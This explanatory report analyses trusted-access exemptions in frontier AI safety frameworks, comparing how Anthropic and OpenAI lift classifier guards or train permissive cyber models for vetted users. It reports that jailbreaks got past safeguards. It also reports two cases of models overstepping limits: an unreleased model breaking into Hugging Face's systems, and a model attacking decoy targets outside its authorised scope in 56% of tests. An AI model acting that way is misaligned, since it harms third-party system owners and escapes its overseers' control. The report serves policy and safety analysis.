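# Trusted-access exemptions in frontier AI safety frameworks, and whether governments must be vetted for them

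## What an exemption is and why developers grant them

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards they will apply to models with dangerous abilities. The safeguards are meant to stop users getting help with weapons or cyberattacks, but they also hinder people with good reasons to ask, such as security engineers and virologists. Some developers therefore loosen or switch off certain safeguards for customers they have checked. This is called an exemption, and a standing scheme through which customers apply for one is called a trusted-access programme. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was granting exemptions by May 2025. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, began piloting a programme for cybersecurity in February 2026.

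### A request that two people would word the same way

Suppose a user describes a known flaw in some server software and asks a model whether an intruder could exploit it in practice. A security engineer might ask this to decide which of her employer's many unpatched flaws to fix this week. A criminal might ask it to choose how to break in. Both can use the same words, and if engineers had some typical phrasing, the criminal could copy it.

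A safeguard that relies only on the text must treat the engineer and the criminal alike. Blocking the request keeps the engineer from doing her work, while allowing it puts the criminal's target at risk. More training does not help, because the text does not contain the information needed to tell the two cases apart. A claim of permission to test the system does not help either, since an impostor can make the same one.

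OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) used an even plainer request, "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could lead to a patch or to a break-in. The company conceded that restrictions meant to prevent harm had made good-faith work harder. When Anthropic explained the cyber safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model in mid-2026, it said the difference between legitimate and harmful work depends on context: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" Developers have to establish both outside the conversation, which they do by vetting, or checking, applicants.

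Biology has the same difficulty. Scientists must grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and those who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated the toxic parts of a snake venom. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives both as examples of dual-use work, which can serve legitimate or harmful ends, and adds that sophisticated attackers know how to disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research.

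### From framework to safeguard

Anthropic's safety framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the RSP worked at the time. The policy defined capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger protection. A model reached the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons once it could "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in getting, making or using such a weapon. Anthropic applied a baseline standard called AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) to models below the threshold. It applied the stricter ASL-3 standard if a model had reached the threshold or if the company could not rule that out. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model under ASL-3. Anthropic applied the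 standard as a precaution, before it had determined whether the model needed it.

Developers use several layers of safeguards against misuse. The oldest is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. Anthropic counted this among its ASL-2 measures. Refusal training is not enough by itself, because people have published many jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that defeat a model's safeguards. The most worrying kind is the universal jailbreak, which works reliably across most questions in a field. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledged that effective universal jailbreaks against refusal training were easy to find for most models at the time.

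ASL-3 therefore added classifier guards, which are separate models that read prompts and answers in real time and block those in a forbidden area. To build them, Anthropic wrote down which uses it prohibited, which weapons-relevant uses it might permit, and which uses were plainly acceptable. It then generated artificial examples of each and trained the classifiers on them. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

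Classifier guards provide much of the protection against misuse. In a public challenge, Anthropic invited people to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model guarded by an earlier version of its classifiers. Of the 339 participants who got past the guard on the first question, four did so on all eight, taking an average of about 50 hours each. The classifiers Anthropic deployed may be less robust than this result suggests, because they were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests.

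The next layer after the real-time guards is offline monitoring, in which slower, more powerful classifiers search stored conversations for signs of misuse. They cannot stop an answer that a user already has, and they work only where the developer keeps records, which matters when a customer asks it to keep none. The last layer is action against the account. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the company may warn a suspected violator or slow, limit, suspend or close the account.

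### What an exemption changes in the layers

In its original ASL-3 form, an exemption removed only one layer of safeguards. Approved customers received what Anthropic called "targeted exemptions from certain classifier actions". Monitoring continued, and Anthropic kept the right to turn the classifiers back on if it saw misuse or use beyond what it had agreed to.

A developer can also loosen the model's own refusals by training a permissive model, a version that refuses less in a given field and is offered only to trusted users. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the company trained the first preview of GPT‑5.5‑Cyber mainly to be more permissive on security tasks and did not intend it to be much more capable than ordinary GPT‑5.5. So the exemption gave trusted users access to abilities the model already had.

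OpenAI published an example of how trusted access changes a model's answers. A user asks for a working demonstration of how to exploit a published flaw in widely used web software. By default, the system flags the chat as a possible security risk, or the model declines and offers to help detect and fix the flaw. For a user with trusted access, the model builds a vulnerable test server, writes code to attack it and documents the steps. If that user then asks it to attack a live system, the model declines, but GPT‑5.5‑Cyber proceeds.

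Some requests stay blocked even for approved users. In mid-2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* distinguished high-risk dual-use work, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, from prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware. Approved users could have the blocks on dual-use work lifted, but not those on prohibited uses.

### Exemptions, policy exceptions and restricted releases

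It is easy to confuse an exemption with two other arrangements that also give a customer something the public does not get.

An exemption changes what the safeguards block, but not the rules of use. Anthropic applies looser classifiers to customers in its programme for security professionals, but its *Cyber Verification Program* states that "The Usage Policy still applies in full." OpenAI likewise holds trusted users to its usage policies. For example, an approved penetration tester, whom companies pay to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, still may not attack a system without its owner's consent, even if no classifier would stop her.

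An exception to a usage policy changes what a customer is allowed to do with a model. Anthropic's policy forbids uses such as weapons design and many forms of surveillance. It also lets the company sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that tailor the policy's restrictions to the customer's public mission and legal powers, if Anthropic judges the contract and safeguards adequate to limit the harm. Anthropic had earlier described "contractual exceptions to our general Usage Policy" for selected agencies. Such a contract does not in itself switch off a classifier, so an agency could have permission for a task and still be blocked from doing it.

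Ordinary users face the same gap between what the policy forbids and what the classifiers block. Anthropic's policy allows security testing with the system owner's authorisation, but its classifiers block much of it. The company tells users that a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

A restricted release limits who can use a model at all. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, under the name Project Glasswing. Two months later it released a newer model in two forms. The public got Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and the Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with safeguards lifted in some areas. Mythos 5 was both a restricted release and an exemption, which helps explain why people conflate the two. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026),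 published in November, again describes one model with two sets of safeguards, and organisations apply for Mythos through verification programmes in cybersecurity and the life sciences. A developer can also restrict a release without granting an exemption, for example by giving a few testers early access to a model with every safeguard in place.

One customer may have all three. A national cyber-defence agency, for example, might use a model closed to the public, with the cyber classifiers off, under a contract that permits work the standard policy forbids. The developer decides each of these separately, so a news report that the agency "has access" may refer to any of them.

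### Wrongful blocks, and the ones that better classifiers cannot fix

A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks. Anthropic called false positives inevitable in any classifier system, and an experiment from the same month shows why they are hard to reduce. When someone reports a new jailbreak, the company can have a language model write many variations on it and retrain the classifier to catch them. Anthropic tested this on about 16,000 prompts from earlier attempts to break its safeguards, training on the older half and testing on the newer. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. But on GPQA-bio, a set of graduate-level biology questions, the share of questions wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic suspected that the retrained classifier had become too quick to block general biology, and expected more harmless training examples to help.

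Those figures are now out of date, and they came from a test set of hard biology questions, so they never reflected a typical user's experience. The trade-off has persisted. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier stopped the technique in over 99% of cases but flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic also builds in a "safety margin" by deliberately blocking some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

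Safeguards affect some users much more than others. At launch, Anthropic said they fired in under 5% of Fable 5 sessions. For most people that is a minor nuisance, particularly as a weaker Claude model answers instead. Biologists were affected more because Anthropic had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. An update in August 2026 cut the biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%, but this mostly helped people with everyday health and study questions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic said the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

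The August update shows the limit of what better classifiers can do. A more precise classifier can learn to allow a question about a blood test because the wording makes clear that it is harmless. The wording of a virologist's question may not make this clear, and Anthropic does not count blocking it as an error, because the classifier is supposed to stop dual-use requests. The developer can then leave the virologist without an answer, unblock the request for everyone, including attackers, or find out who is asking. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* takes the last option for selected institutions, on the grounds that standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

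Developers have other motives too. Exemptions make strict safeguards easier to defend, because a company can release a model widely with broad blocks and make separate arrangements for the professionals those blocks affect most. Anthropic also argued that the chance to apply for an exemption gives legitimate users less reason to look for jailbreaks, which is plausible, though the company offered no measurement of it. Developers also have a commercial interest, since a security firm that keeps running into refusals may take its business elsewhere. A developer therefore has something to gain from granting an exemption, though this doesn't make the practice unsafe.

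The same safeguards report lists the exemption itself as a route to misuse, because a weapon-maker might win approval as a trusted customer or steal a real customer's access key. Anthropic judged this unlikely because of its vetting, its monitoring and the security it demands of trusted users. The ASL-3 standard required such substitutes to give as much assurance as the safeguard they replace. The first question about any exemption is therefore what the developer replaced the safeguard with, and whether the replacement protects as well.

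The other question is whether governments themselves are vetted. Anthropic is more cautious with applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because the risk that someone will pass on or repurpose the capability is higher. A contractor that works for an intelligence service can therefore expect a closer look, but it is much less clear whether anyone looks as closely at the service itself. Anthropic also cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Yet governments are the only class of customer for which its usage policy expressly provides tailored terms.

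## What the frameworks say about trusted users

In their safety frameworks, developers write very little about exemptions for trusted users. Anthropic's main clause was three sentences long in 2025, and by 2026 the company had cut it to one item in a list. The wording still matters because outsiders have little else to hold a developer to when it switches off a safeguard for a virologist or a security firm.

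### Four questions to ask of a clause

Suppose a developer promised that "trusted partners may receive appropriate access" to its models. A vaccine laboratory could not tell from this whether it was eligible, and a critic could never show that the developer had broken its word. A more useful clause would answer four questions:

- Who may qualify? A developer can describe eligible users by their work, their reliability or their history with the company. It can also promise only to write criteria later.
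- What must replace the safeguard? A strict clause makes the developer show that the new controls protect as well as the old one did. A looser clause asks only whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
- Who decides? Approving a scheme is different from approving each customer who applies under it, and a framework may cover only the scheme.
- What does the developer publish? Without some account of the controls and how well they work, nobody outside the company can check the other three answers.

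What a developer has committed to also depends on the verbs it uses. A developer that writes that it "will" demonstrate something has made a commitment, but one that writes that its controls "could include" identity checks has only given an example and can leave those checks out.

### How Anthropic's clause took shape

Anthropic's first RSP, in September 2023, allowed tiered access, meaning the company could offer a dangerous model to a small group of vetted users with legitimate work to do. Anthropic revised this in version 2.0, in October 2024, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Models open to the general public still had to pass intensive red-teaming, in which experts attack the safeguards to find weaknesses. For internal use, safety testing and "sufficiently trusted users", Anthropic would instead require a combination of access controls and monitoring.

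There is a practical reason to treat trusted users differently. Red-teamers test whether a stranger can get past a safeguard such as a classifier guard. Once the developer has switched the guard off for a customer, that customer's version of the model would fail the test every time. The developer instead has to show that the customer is unlikely to misuse the model and that someone would notice if the customer did.

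Anthropic's changelog applies the same formula to employees, testers and customers, though they pose different problems. A company can monitor its own staff on its own computers, and a hired tester usually works to an agreed plan for a limited time. A customer may use the model every day on systems the developer never sees.

Anthropic (2026) also described the access system it planned to build, in an explicitly non-binding statement on its page of policy updates. Staff would judge potential partners on "their overall trustworthiness and the beneficial nature of their use-case". Both criteria matter, since a reputable firm may not need dangerous help, and people nobody can vouch for may be running a worthwhile project. Anthropic called this vetting a "compensating control", a term auditors use for a measure that replaces a required one.

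### Criterion 6 and "equivalent levels of assurance"

The binding text was in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, which took effect the same month the company released Claude Opus 4. The policy listed seven criteria for the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, the part of ASL-3 that deals with misuse, and the sixth covered trusted users.

Criterion 6 required Anthropic to establish criteria for when it could share a version of a model with reduced safeguards, and to show that "an alternative set of controls will provide equivalent levels of assurance". Under the clause, these controls "could include" user vetting, secure access controls, monitoring, log retention and incident response plans, so no single one was compulsory.

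"Assurance" here means confidence that nobody will cause catastrophic harm with the model. The replacement safeguard can work differently from the original. For example, a person reviewing logs is far slower than a classifier guard, but a developer could argue that the two give equal assurance if the customer is well known, few of its staff have access and the logs would identify whoever misused the model. This argument gets weaker as the number of customers grows.

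Anthropic did not say how to measure equivalence or give a figure for the safeguard being replaced. In a footnote to the red-teaming criterion, the company declined to set a pass mark because the right one would depend on factors such as the quality of its monitoring and how quickly it could respond to jailbreaks. Whoever applied criterion 6 therefore had to compare two quantities that the policy left undefined. The clause still placed the burden of proof on Anthropic, which could not rely on a customer's good reputation without showing that the result was as safe.

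The other criteria still applied to trusted customers. Red-teaming was limited to "generally accessible systems", but Anthropic had to map the threats, build several layers of defence, fix breaches promptly and monitor the system's performance for trusted customers too. The seventh criterion extended these duties to models running in a partner's environment. The standard therefore covered a trusted user who reached Claude through another company's cloud service, even if that company had different safeguards.

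Under version 2.2, staff compiled a Safeguards Report arguing that the company's measures met the requirements. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, made the final decision on whether they did. They had to share that decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in Anthropic's governance, before going ahead, and the company had to re-approve the safeguards at least once a year. The policy did not specify who would approve an individual applicant. The Responsible Scaling Officer had to review major contracts for consistency with the policy, which would cover a large partnership but perhaps not a small laboratory's application.

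Anthropic also promised to publish key materials about its evaluations and deployments, with sensitive information removed. It did not promise to publish its criteria for admitting trusted users or the number of them.

Criterion 6 applied less widely than its wording suggests, because under version 2.2 only the threshold for CBRN weapons triggered the ASL-3 Deployment Standard. Anthropic had set no threshold for cyberattacks. It listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate and said it would consider "tiered access controls or phased deployments" for models with advanced cyber abilities. Anthropic therefore had to show equivalent assurance to exempt a virologist but not to exempt a penetration tester, although cybersecurity later became one of the main fields in which developers grant exemptions.

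### What happened when the criterion became a plan

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this structure with version 3.0. Earlier versions had tied each capability level to mitigations the company had to have in place. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not implement adequate mitigations before reaching the next level. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the industry. The company's reason was that one developer holding back does little good if less careful rivals continue.

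Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework now includes exemptions among the company's own plans, in the row for models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve on its ASL-3 protections, which include classifier guards, red-teaming, bug bounties and "access controls for trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards". It adds that "Specifics may change" but that its measures will remain at least as robust over time. None of the changes logged between versions 3.0 and 3.4 concerns trusted users, so this wording probably dates from version 3.0, in February.

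The largest loss is the central comparison in criterion 6, which in 2025 required Anthropic to show that the controls on a trusted user gave as much assurance as the safeguard it had removed. The 2026 promise instead compares the company's current protections with its earlier ones. If Anthropic made its public classifiers much harder to defeat but checked trusted customers less carefully, it could argue that its measures as a whole were still as robust as before. Under criterion 6, it would have had to defend the weaker checks separately.

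The policy no longer includes the duty to write admission criteria or the list of example controls. Anthropic might fairly answer that the old test still applies, because it promises in the plan to maintain its existing ASL-3 protections, which it designed to satisfy criterion 6, but that reading depends on a link to an earlier announcement. Anthropic says in an appendix that it found specific lists of controls "overly rigid" for future levels of capability, and that it now prefers to ask what argument a developer should be able to make. Yet its recommendations for the industry include no separate argument for trusted users. Under them, a developer should show that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using its products. A trusted user is presumably one of those individuals, and the developer would have to work out how the argument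 changes when the classifier is off.

Publication improved, because Anthropic must now issue a Risk Report every three to six months describing the mitigations for each covered model and how effective they are. If the company later departs from a practice it has described, it must track and report any noteworthy change, and make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. An outsider could therefore learn that Anthropic had loosened its vetting, though possibly only months afterwards.

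Some details may never become public, because Anthropic may redact its Risk Reports to meet contractual obligations or national security restrictions. It cites the organisations it works with as an example of what it may need to protect. It must disclose that each redaction exists, but outside review is compulsory only if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. A heavily redacted account of trusted access to a model below that threshold could be published without outside review, unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust asked for it.

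The same two officers make the final decision in both versions. Under version 2.2, they had to inform the board and the Trust before a deployment. Under version 3.4, they approve the Risk Report and then promptly share it, unless the case for going ahead rests heavily on comparisons with other developers' models, in which case the board and the Trust must approve it themselves.

The 2026 table still has no row for cyberattacks, though it has rows for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research. Anthropic's exemptions for security professionals therefore rest on the terms of its programmes, with no matching clause in the RSP.

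Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was the fifth edition in under five months. Anthropic has committed to publishing any later version by the date it takes effect and to logging the differences, so anyone relying on the clause can check whether it has changed.

### OpenAI treats trust as a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, treats trusted access as one of the ways to make a model safe enough to deploy, whereas Anthropic had treated it as a departure from the normal safeguards.

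The framework sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in cybersecurity, for example, if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Before deploying such a model, OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must identify every plausible way a malicious user could cause harm on that scale and address each one with at least one of three claims.

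OpenAI uses "robustness" to mean the claim that users cannot get dangerous help from the model, because it refuses and withstands jailbreaks. "Usage monitoring" is the claim that OpenAI would catch misuse before it did unacceptable damage. "Trust-based access" is the claim that the people who have the model will not use it in a way that creates a risk of severe harm.

If OpenAI gives a security firm a model that refuses less, OpenAI can no longer rely on refusals to stop the firm's staff from misusing it. It can argue instead that the staff are trustworthy, that monitoring would catch misuse, or both. Because the framework calls for "one or more" of the claims, OpenAI could in principle address a given threat by arguing only that the users are trustworthy.

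This test differs from Anthropic's criterion 6. Suppose a classifier nearly eliminates a risk, while vetting leaves it higher but still very low. Vetting would fail a test of equivalence, but it could pass OpenAI's test if the company judged the remaining risk of severe harm small enough. Conversely, a replacement could match a poor safeguard and still leave too much risk to meet OpenAI's standard. OpenAI's approach has the advantage of focusing on the harm itself, but it gives the company more room for judgement because "sufficiently" has no numerical threshold.

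The framework's claim about trust covers only severe harm, for which it sets a high threshold. A trusted user who used a model to steal a company's customer records would be committing a serious crime, but a single theft would probably fall far short of that threshold. OpenAI says its wider safety measures deal with smaller harms.

### The example controls and their one test

An appendix to the framework gives examples of safeguards that could support each claim. For trust-based access, OpenAI suggests gradually extending a model to wider groups of users. It would judge trustworthiness from existing customer relationships and from "know your customer" checks, a practice borrowed from banking in which a business confirms its clients' identities. These checks make misuse traceable to a real person and make it harder for banned users to return under new names.

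OpenAI also suggests tailoring usage policies and access conditions to particular users. For instance, it could limit how many requests a customer sends or decide who may fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data). So trusted users need not all have the same permissions.

OpenAI must decide how to measure the effectiveness of each safeguard it chooses and set a level the safeguard has to reach. The appendix suggests tests for the other two claims. To test robustness, the company could count how often expert attackers succeed for a given amount of effort, or use the results of public jailbreak contests. To test monitoring, it could measure how much misuse its detectors catch and how long its staff take to act.

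OpenAI's framework lists one test for trust-based access, which is to release the model to a wider group of users while watching carefully for abuse. This is nearly the same as the first control on the list, so the test largely repeats the measure it is meant to check. The test also depends on monitoring, which is supposed to support a separate claim. If the monitors miss a careful attacker, OpenAI will find no abuse and may conclude that its users were trustworthy. And the test can reveal that someone should not have been admitted only after that person has had access.

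In the appendix's section on monitoring, OpenAI suggests a better test of identity checks, which is to measure how easily a red team can create multiple accounts without detection. A developer could test its vetting the same way, by submitting false applications and counting how many its staff approve. OpenAI describes the whole appendix as illustrative and not a definitive checklist, so the company may use such a test but isn't required to.

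### When an exemption calls for a new Safeguards Report

OpenAI sets out its case in a Safeguards Report, as Anthropic did under its earlier policy. The report lists the ways a deployment could lead to severe harm, matches each to safeguards, and assesses how well the safeguards work and what risk is left. OpenAI can reuse much of the report from one release to the next.

Because the case is valid only under its assumed conditions, the framework also covers an existing model if OpenAI changes its deployment conditions so much that the earlier report is "no longer reasonably applicable". This applies even if the model is no more capable than before. OpenAI's examples of such changes are allowing users to fine-tune a model, releasing its weights (the numerical values that make up the model) so that anyone can run it, and adding significant new features.

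Lifting safeguards for trusted users can have the same effect as the examples, though it is not among them. Suppose a report concludes that a model is safe because it refuses to write working exploits, and OpenAI then gives a thousand security engineers a version that agrees to write them. The report's central argument no longer applies to those engineers, so OpenAI needs another one. If the original report had already described the engineers, the checks on them and the monitoring of their accounts, it might still cover the new arrangement. Admitting ten more engineers under the same checks would hardly affect that report's argument, but admitting anyone with a company email address would undermine it.

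The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI staff appointed by the company's leadership, decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. It can find the safeguards adequate, ask for more evidence or recommend different conditions for the deployment. Those conditions could include restricting the release to a few vetted organisations, if the group thought the model safe with them but too dangerous for general release. The claim of trust-based access applies whether or not OpenAI has loosened the model's refusals, because it concerns who has the model.

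The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and may act without the group. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. As with Anthropic, these rules apply to deployments, and the framework does not say who approves an individual applicant. OpenAI promises to publish information about the safeguards on models above the High threshold, but may redact or summarise it to protect safety or intellectual property.

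OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, was written to meet legal duties in California and the European Union. It has no clause on trusted access and says only that the company considers a model's "release and distribution strategy" when choosing safeguards. Its threshold for serious risk is much lower than the Preparedness Framework's, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. For models under EU law, OpenAI commits to updating its report to regulators if further training or a new use materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk. A permissive model trained for security work could meet that condition. When it published the document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

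### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

Three months later, on 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting that foundation. One of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a forthcoming model called Astra looked as if it might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework.

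The changes it described concern training and internal testing: isolating research systems from the internet, monitoring models as they work, and gathering more evidence that they behave as intended. The announcement does not mention trusted access, which is understandable because the incident involved a model that OpenAI had not released to anyone.

The old thresholds stayed in use in the meantime. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level. At the end of that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. Until OpenAI publishes a successor, version 2 remains the text to consult on trusted access.

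Astra exposes a gap in version 2 of OpenAI's framework, which gives no guidance on what a customer should have to show before using a Critical model with fewer safeguards. OpenAI wrote its example controls for models at the High level. For the Critical level, it said it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before it had such a model. Guidance on customer access to Critical models is the first thing to look for in any new version.

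### Other developers

Four other large developers give the subject less space. The table compares their 2025 frameworks with the clauses from Anthropic and OpenAI. These companies revise their policies often, so anyone judging a current exemption should check for a newer version.

| Developer and framework | Provision for selected users | What must replace a lifted safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 | Trusted users may be exempt from classifier guards | Protections as a whole must stay at least as robust |
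| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* 2 | Trust in users can count as a safeguard | The remaining risk of severe harm must be sufficiently small |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | User verification is one possible safeguard | Silent |
| Microsoft, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Trusted users may get an advanced model before general release | Silent |
| Meta, *Frontier AI Framework* | A core research team keeps access to a high-risk model that Meta does not release | Silent |
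| Amazon, *Frontier Model Safety Framework* | Silent | Silent |

Microsoft provides for a restricted release, which may or may not include an exemption from safeguards. It is meant to let the company see how a model performs in use before everyone has it. Meta's rule covers whether to release a model at all, which leaves little room for a customer who needs one safeguard lifted. Google DeepMind comes closer to a trusted-user exemption, because it requires an internal body to approve the safety argument for a dangerous model before release, and that argument could take verified users into account. The company does not say what it would have to prove about those users.

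A developer can grant exemptions that its framework does not mention, as Anthropic does through its programme for security professionals. The rules for these exemptions are in programme terms, help pages and contracts. Anthropic's board must approve any change to the RSP, and the company must log the change publicly, but the RSP sets no such procedure for changing a help page.

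## Choosing which safeguards to lift, and for whom

A developer can switch off a classifier guard for a trusted customer, offer them a permissive model, or restrict a model to a short list of organisations. Between them, Anthropic and OpenAI have tried all three since 2025, mostly in cybersecurity, and they have openly disagreed about how many people should get access.

### Switching off a classifier for one customer

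Anthropic's 2025 exemption for biology is the simplest arrangement. A vaccine laboratory with an exemption would use the same Claude Opus 4 as everyone else, but with some of the classifier blocks turned off. Anthropic could turn them back on if the laboratory went beyond the agreed work.

An exemption like this is small and easy to undo. The developer does not need to train or test a second model, and it can limit the change to one customer and one field. Anthropic takes much the same approach with security professionals through its Cyber Verification Program.

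Exempting a user from a classifier helps only if the classifier was blocking their requests. Often the model itself would have refused anyway, and OpenAI has measured how often. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers of the company's trusted-access programme for cybersecurity, now called Daybreak. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, removes the classifiers that screen security-related requests to a general-purpose model. The higher tier, Daybreak Red, adds models trained specifically for security work.

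The company then tested how often each model completed advanced requests, such as building exploit chains (several flaws used one after another), getting past a login, and gaining more control over a system than an account should have. GPT‑5.6 Sol, the general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of the requests with every safeguard on and 2.0% with Blue. Removing the classifiers made almost no difference because the model refused nearly everything they would have blocked.

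The test covers only the hardest requests, so it doesn't measure how Blue handles more routine defence, such as analysing malware or checking that a patch works. OpenAI recommends Blue to most security teams for that work, but the announcement included no comparable figure for it.

Classifier exemptions may unlock even less in future. OpenAI trained more of the protection into Astra, which it released in September 2026. On OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT‑5.6 Sol. This protects better against unvetted users, but the more refusals a developer trains into a model, the less a trusted customer gains when the developer switches off a classifier.

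There may be a way round this. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes training Astra so that its refusals can be made stricter for users flagged as potentially high risk. A developer that can do this could presumably also loosen refusals for accounts it trusts, without training a separate model. OpenAI does offer ordinary Astra with fewer refusals to customers in its top tier, though its help pages don't explain how this works.

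### Training a model that refuses less

A permissive model avoids the refusals that remain after a user is exempted from classifiers. On the same set of advanced requests, GPT‑5.5‑Cyber completed 57.3% and its successor, GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, completed 95.0%.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a Mac program that bypasses the prompts protecting stored passwords and decrypts the Chrome browser's cookies, which can keep someone logged in to a website. GPT‑5.6 Sol refused both with its classifiers on and with Blue. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber also refused, but GPT‑5.6‑Cyber helped. A hired tester might use such a tool to show a client what an intruder could take from a stolen laptop, but a thief could use it to take over the owner's accounts. A higher completion rate therefore makes the model less frustrating for professionals, but an impostor who gets through the vetting will also meet fewer refusals.

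OpenAI introduced more permissive models in steps. When it launched the programme in February 2026, as Trusted Access for Cyber, its strongest cyber model was GPT‑5.3‑Codex. Individuals could verify their identity to have less of their work blocked, and teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only scheme. In April the company added GPT‑5.4‑Cyber for users in the highest tier. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, this model could reverse-engineer compiled programs, so defenders could look for malware or flaws in software without its source code. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber followed in May.

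The first preview of GPT‑5.5‑Cyber was mainly a version of a publicly available model that refused fewer requests. In June, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced an update that was also more capable. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, GPT‑5.5‑Cyber scored 39.5%, compared with 25.95% for ordinary GPT‑5.5. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, the gap was smaller, at 85.6% to 81.8%.

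This makes admitting the wrong person more dangerous. The first preview would have let a criminal avoid some refusals, which a good jailbreak of the public model might also have done, but the June version would have given them a better tool for attacking software than any jailbreak of GPT‑5.5 could provide.

Special training doesn't improve everything, though. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber did worse than GPT‑5.6 Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributed to shorter, less detailed reports. The ordinary model with Blue also did better on ExploitBench, a harder test of writing exploits, under the standard step limit. A security team could therefore reasonably want both models and use the permissive one only when the other refuses.

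A separate model also means more work for the developer, which has to assess it separately against the safety framework. OpenAI found that GPT‑5.6‑Cyber reached its High threshold for cybersecurity but not its Critical one. It released the model to customers before publishing the system card, which details the model's safety tests, and promised to publish it later.

Vetting users also doesn't stop a model from overstepping its instructions. An honest tester may have permission to attack one server, but the model may also attack the server next to it if that is the quickest way to finish. OpenAI tested for this with very hard hacking tasks and decoy targets that the model was not supposed to touch. Without its usual safeguards, GPT‑5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI built GPT‑5.6‑Cyber on GPT‑5.6 Sol, but the 56% figure doesn't describe the cyber version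 and may not carry over to it.

OpenAI acknowledged in August that running models with reduced safeguards carries risks from misalignment as well as misuse. In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* described a new permissive model as trained to stay within the scope researchers set. A developer deciding what to lift should therefore separate the safeguards that restrain the user from those that restrain the model, because a customer's good character is a reason to relax only the first kind.

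### Keeping the whole model back

In April 2026 Anthropic considered its model Claude Mythos Preview too good at finding and exploiting security flaws to release widely. About 40 organisations were getting access through Project Glasswing, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*.

A restricted release makes most sense when a developer has a dangerous model and no safeguard it trusts. A developer that exempts one customer from a classifier is assuming that the classifier is good enough for everyone else. In June, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic had earlier decided no existing safeguards were good enough for Mythos. Restricting the release also means the developer doesn't have to work out in advance which requests are dangerous.

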